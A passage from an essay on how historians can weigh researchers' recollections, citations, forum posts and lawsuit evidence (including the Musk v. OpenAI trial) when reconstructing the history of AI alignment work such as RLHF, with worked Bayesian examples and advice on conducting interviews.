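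Say we start with an illustrative 30% chance that B, not A, proposed the new plan, which is odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Then we find an interview in which A credits B. We think, again with illustrative numbers, that A would do this with probability 0.6 if B had proposed the plan and 0.05 if A had. The likelihood ratio is 12, so the odds rise to about 5.1 and the probability to about 84%.

Now suppose we have only B's podcast interview, in which he credits himself. We think he would do so with probability 0.8 if he had proposed the plan and 0.4 if he hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the probability that he proposed it only to about 46%. His claim is weak evidence because he might well have made it anyway.

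A second witness then repeats B's story. If this person learned it from B, the ratio might be 1.2, slightly above 1 because a colleague who knew the story was false might not have passed it on. This raises the probability to about 51%. If ten people repeated the story and we multiplied by 1.2 for each of them, we would reach 84%, as though A had admitted it. That would be a mistake, because all ten got the story from B.

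If A and B each claim the plan, and each is twice as likely to claim it when it was theirs as when it wasn't, the two claims cancel out and the probability that it was B's returns to 30%. If B instead talks about the project for an hour without saying the plan was his, that probability falls to about 13%, on the same assumptions about him.

The results depend on the inputs as follows:

| Evidence and assumptions | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Probability that B proposed the plan |
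|---|---|---|---|
| A credits B (0.6 if true, 0.05 if false) | 30% | 12 | 84% |
| The same, but managers seldom propose such plans | 10% | 12 | 57% |
| The same, but they do so half the time | 50% | 12 | 92% |
| A is more likely to credit B when B did it (0.9 and 0.05) | 30% | 18 | 89% |
| A is more likely to credit B by mistake (0.6 and 0.17) | 30% | 3.5 | 60% |
| B credits himself (0.8 and 0.4) | 30% | 2 | 46% |
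| B credits himself, but seldom claims others' ideas (0.8 and 0.1) | 30% | 8 | 77% |
| B would claim the plan whatever had happened (0.8 and 0.8) | 30% | 1 | 30% |

The result usually depends most on how likely the speaker would be to say this if it were false. Raising the chance that A would say it if it were true from 0.6 to 0.9 moves the answer by only five percentage points, but raising the chance that A would say it if it were false from 0.05 to 0.17 lowers the answer by 24. The 0.17 is close to the rate at which participants in the experiment by Hollins and colleagues credited their own ideas to a partner after a week.

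We shouldn't treat a participant's account as nearly infallible just because it credits someone else, as when Christiano credits Amodei with the use of real human feedback.

Nobody has counted how often managers propose changes of plan, so the prior is also a guess. The calculation assumes that the plan came from either A or B, but it might have come from a third person or from a conversation between A and B. The calculation is mainly useful because it makes people state their assumptions, so two historians who disagree about B can find out whether they disagree about managers in general or about B's honesty.

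### Are citations more reliable?

Researchers choose a paper's references before they know whether the paper will be famous, so hindsight about its success can't affect the list. But they cite papers for many reasons besides influence.

For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed 63,049 corresponding authors whose papers were published in 2015. The survey, sent in early 2018, asked each author about two of the works they had cited, mainly how much each work had influenced the research choices in their paper. The team received answers from 9,380 authors about 17,154 citations.

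After the team excluded self-citations, 54% of the citations reflected at most a minor influence, such as an extra sentence in the discussion. Only 17.6% reflected a major influence, meaning the cited work had motivated the whole project or shaped a core part of the paper, such as its theory or method.

Highly cited works were more likely to have had a major influence on the researchers who cited them. The estimated chance was 6.2% for a work with one citation, 15.6% for a work with 1,000 and 20.6% for a work with 10,000. So even extremely well-known works usually hadn't had a major influence on the researchers citing them. The survey covered 15 fields, from oncology to linguistics, but not computer science, so the figures for machine learning may differ.

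These answers are also participants' accounts, and Teplitskiy and colleagues acknowledge Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about such reports. They chose fairly recent papers to reduce errors of memory. In an experiment, they also showed a random 15% of respondents how often other papers had cited the work in question. Seeing a low count made respondents think less of the work's quality but, according to the supplement to *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, did not measurably change how much influence they reported. For less-cited works, the estimated change was 0.006 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.056.

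That is good evidence that respondents weren't adjusting their answers much to look respectable. It doesn't rule out honest mistakes, because someone who never noticed what prompted a decision would give the same wrong answer with or without the citation count.

It also matters which author a historian asks. Respondents knew less about references that a co-author had added, and rated them as less influential. If a researcher says "that paper didn't affect us," that may be true of them but not of a co-author.

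Some researchers admit to citing for strategic reasons. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), 46% of respondents said they cited authors because of their popularity, 32% thought it important to please a journal by citing its papers, and 26% cited people to stay on good terms with them.

Reference lists also leave out much of what influenced a paper. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, examined articles in biogeography, the study of where species live, to work out what earlier research the articles relied on. They found that most of the influence went uncited. Authors cited some types of influential article but not others, and they made extensive use of work that hardly anyone cited. Biogeography may be an extreme case, but alignment researchers also rely on work that papers seldom cite, such as forum posts and shared code.

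Citations and interviews share several faults. The same people produce both, and in either they may name a respected source instead of an embarrassing one. Neither can include an influence the researcher never noticed, or the earlier source of an idea the researcher learned second-hand. Projects that fail early tend to leave neither a paper nor an interview.

Some faults affect only interviews or only reference lists. Memories fade, and they change once the outcome is known, while a printed reference stays the same. But reviewers can demand a reference, and a page limit can force one to be cut, and neither affects what a researcher says on a podcast. An interview can also cover motives, arguments and conversations that a reference list can't record.

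When a researcher's interview and their paper's reference list agree about an influence, the agreement is useful evidence, provided that the researcher didn't reread the paper to prepare for the interview. If they did, they may only be repeating the reference list.

### Records that can test a memory

Public forums are the easiest place to start, because alignment researchers argued there under their own names or stable pseudonyms. A dated comment can show what someone believed and who replied to them. But authors can edit old posts, as Christiano did when he added his footnote, so it helps to compare the current text with an archived copy from the time. People also wrote these comments for an audience, and may have been more candid in private.

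Preprint servers usually keep each version of a paper with its date. If a reference first appears in the second version, the authors may have learned of the work after finishing their own, or a reader may have complained about the omission. Some conferences, including ICLR, also publish their reviews, so a historian might be able to check Chan's recollection that ICLR reviewers discouraged him from mentioning cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

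Code logs are good evidence of the order of technical steps because they record when someone saved a change. However, programmers can alter the dates, and the person who typed the code may not have had the idea.

Outsiders rarely see a technology company's internal messages unless somebody leaks them or a court makes the company hand them over.

### What the Musk lawsuit made public

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided much of its early funding, first sued the company in February 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the non-profit mission he had funded. Before the trial, the newsletter Sources reported that the court had unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of depositions (sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial) that most of the main figures gave in 2025. More documents came out once the trial began in April 2026. The Verge (2026) lists the exhibits,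 which include a June 2015 email exchange in which Altman outlined a plan for an AI laboratory to Musk. Earlier releases included emails between Altman and Sutskever and entries from Greg Brockman's diary.

These records differ in value. The 2015 emails date from the time of the events, before OpenAI existed, while the 2025 depositions recall events up to ten years old. The witnesses testified under oath, and opposing lawyers could confront them with documents, which podcast hosts seldom do. But the witnesses' own lawyers had probably prepared them, and they knew what was at stake.

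Cross-examination can show that a participant's account is too simple. Musk spent three days on the witness stand, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reported that the questioning cast some doubt on his version of events.

In one of the released messages, sent in February 2023, Altman told Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you" (Fortune, 2026). That same month he wrote publicly that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start the company. Both statements can be true, but Altman was trying to calm Musk down in the text and replying to a critic in the post, so each remark suited its purpose. The text was private, so he was less likely to be performing for the public, but that doesn't make the text impartial.

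The trial also depended on when Musk learned of OpenAI's change. He said he did not understand its full extent until 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. If Musk had known early, he had sued too late under the law, so both sides had a large financial interest in when he learned of the change.

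On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The deadlines for his different claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, so the verdict does not confirm either side's history of the company. Musk said he would appeal, but an appeal may not produce much new evidence, because appeals courts normally work from the evidence already presented.

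Lawyers, like historians, look for earlier versions of a participant's account, and other lawsuits may bring more of them to light. In May 2026 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give the depositions of Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella to its opponents in a set of copyright cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), the depositions could show inconsistency about how commercial OpenAI's use of copyrighted works was. The order did not by itself make the full depositions public.

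Opponents in a lawsuit chose these records. Each side asked for documents that might hurt the other and showed the jury those that helped its own case. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports on its blog that Musk's lawyers presented Brockman's 2017 diary entries as proof of deception, while OpenAI objected that the extracts lacked context. Historians would need the full diary to judge who was right. But opponents also bring out material that nobody would have volunteered for an oral history.

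The volume of documents is also a problem. In *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, PC Gamer's writer admits they may have skimmed some of them. Most readers will know the documents through extracts that journalists picked because they were surprising.

The best-known exhibits concern OpenAI's founding, control and money. They can help with claims about resources, such as who paid for the laboratory where Christiano and Amodei later worked. The lawyers had little reason to ask who suggested training a reward model, or why Radford's team wanted a larger GPT-2, so the files are unlikely to resolve those questions.

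### How to do the next interviews

The best time to interview researchers is before anyone knows whether their project will succeed. An interviewer could visit several teams every six months and ask what they are working on, where the idea came from and what they expect to happen. This would be expensive because most of the projects would fail, but the recordings of the few that succeeded would be free of hindsight about the result. The recordings of the failures would also help correct for survivorship bias.

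Interviewers should bring documents, such as emails or notebooks, but record what the person remembers before showing them. They should then record any changes to the account. This keeps the original memory separate from anything the person works out on seeing the document. Historians have had difficulty separating the two when checking scientists' memories against their notebooks.

Asking about abandoned work takes some preparation, because a general question like "What failed?" tends to produce a short, amusing story. A list of old project names, withdrawn papers or unused code gives people something specific to explain. The interviewer can then ask where each idea came from before asking why it ended.

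Junior staff and outsiders often know things that the leaders don't. An engineer may remember that the new plan was already running on someone's computer before the manager proposed it. A researcher at another company can say whether people there were trying the same thing. These people may be harder to interview because they depend on the leaders for references or have signed confidentiality agreements. An interviewer can offer to keep a recording closed for ten years. The interviewer should also note who refused to take part.

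The full recording should go to an archive, along with the questions, the consent form and a list of any cuts. Later listeners can then check for hesitations, leading questions and misheard names.

But archives can't always keep a promise of secrecy. Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that their interviews would stay closed until they died, but in 2011 prosecutors demanded the tapes, and American courts made the college hand some over. AI companies now face many lawsuits, so interviewers should tell researchers that a court might open a sealed recording. Some will then say less, but it would be wrong to let them speak without knowing the risk.

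### Can different accounts add up to one history?

In *Writing an Intellectual History of Scientific Development* (1976), the sociologist Steve Woolgar examined differing accounts of the discovery of pulsars, stars that send out regular pulses of radio waves. He objected to historians averaging such accounts into one true history, as though each were the truth plus some error. People put an account together for a particular occasion and purpose, he argued, and so does the historian who decides which parts to believe.

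People can give different dates for the same discovery without misremembering anything. In August 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, noticed an odd signal on her charts. In November she and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, found that it pulsed regularly, and in December she found a second source, which made it much less likely that the first was interference. Someone could date the discovery of pulsars to any of these three months. Averaging August and December gives October, when none of these events happened.

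The objection partly applies to documents too, because scientists also write history in them. Wilson argues in *Science's Imagined Pasts* that writing history is part of doing science. A paper's related-work section is one example. The two versions of the 2017 paper on human preferences describe its predecessors differently.

Woolgar is right about averaging, but a historian can weigh accounts without averaging them. Einstein remembered learning about Michelson's experiment after 1905, but a letter he wrote in 1899 suggests he knew of it earlier. A historian should give the letter more weight, rather than choose a date in between, because Einstein wrote it for an unrelated purpose. Accounts made for different purposes tend to have different faults, so a historian can use one to correct another.

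The purpose of an account can also explain a disagreement, as it mostly does with Amodei's various reasons for scaling up language models.

Woolgar's objection is strongest against claims that don't refer to a definite event. We can sensibly put a probability on whether B sent a message proposing the new plan before the meeting, but not on whether B invented the method while people disagree about what counts as inventing it, as they do with RLHF. In such cases a historian should report what each person did and leave open who invented the method.
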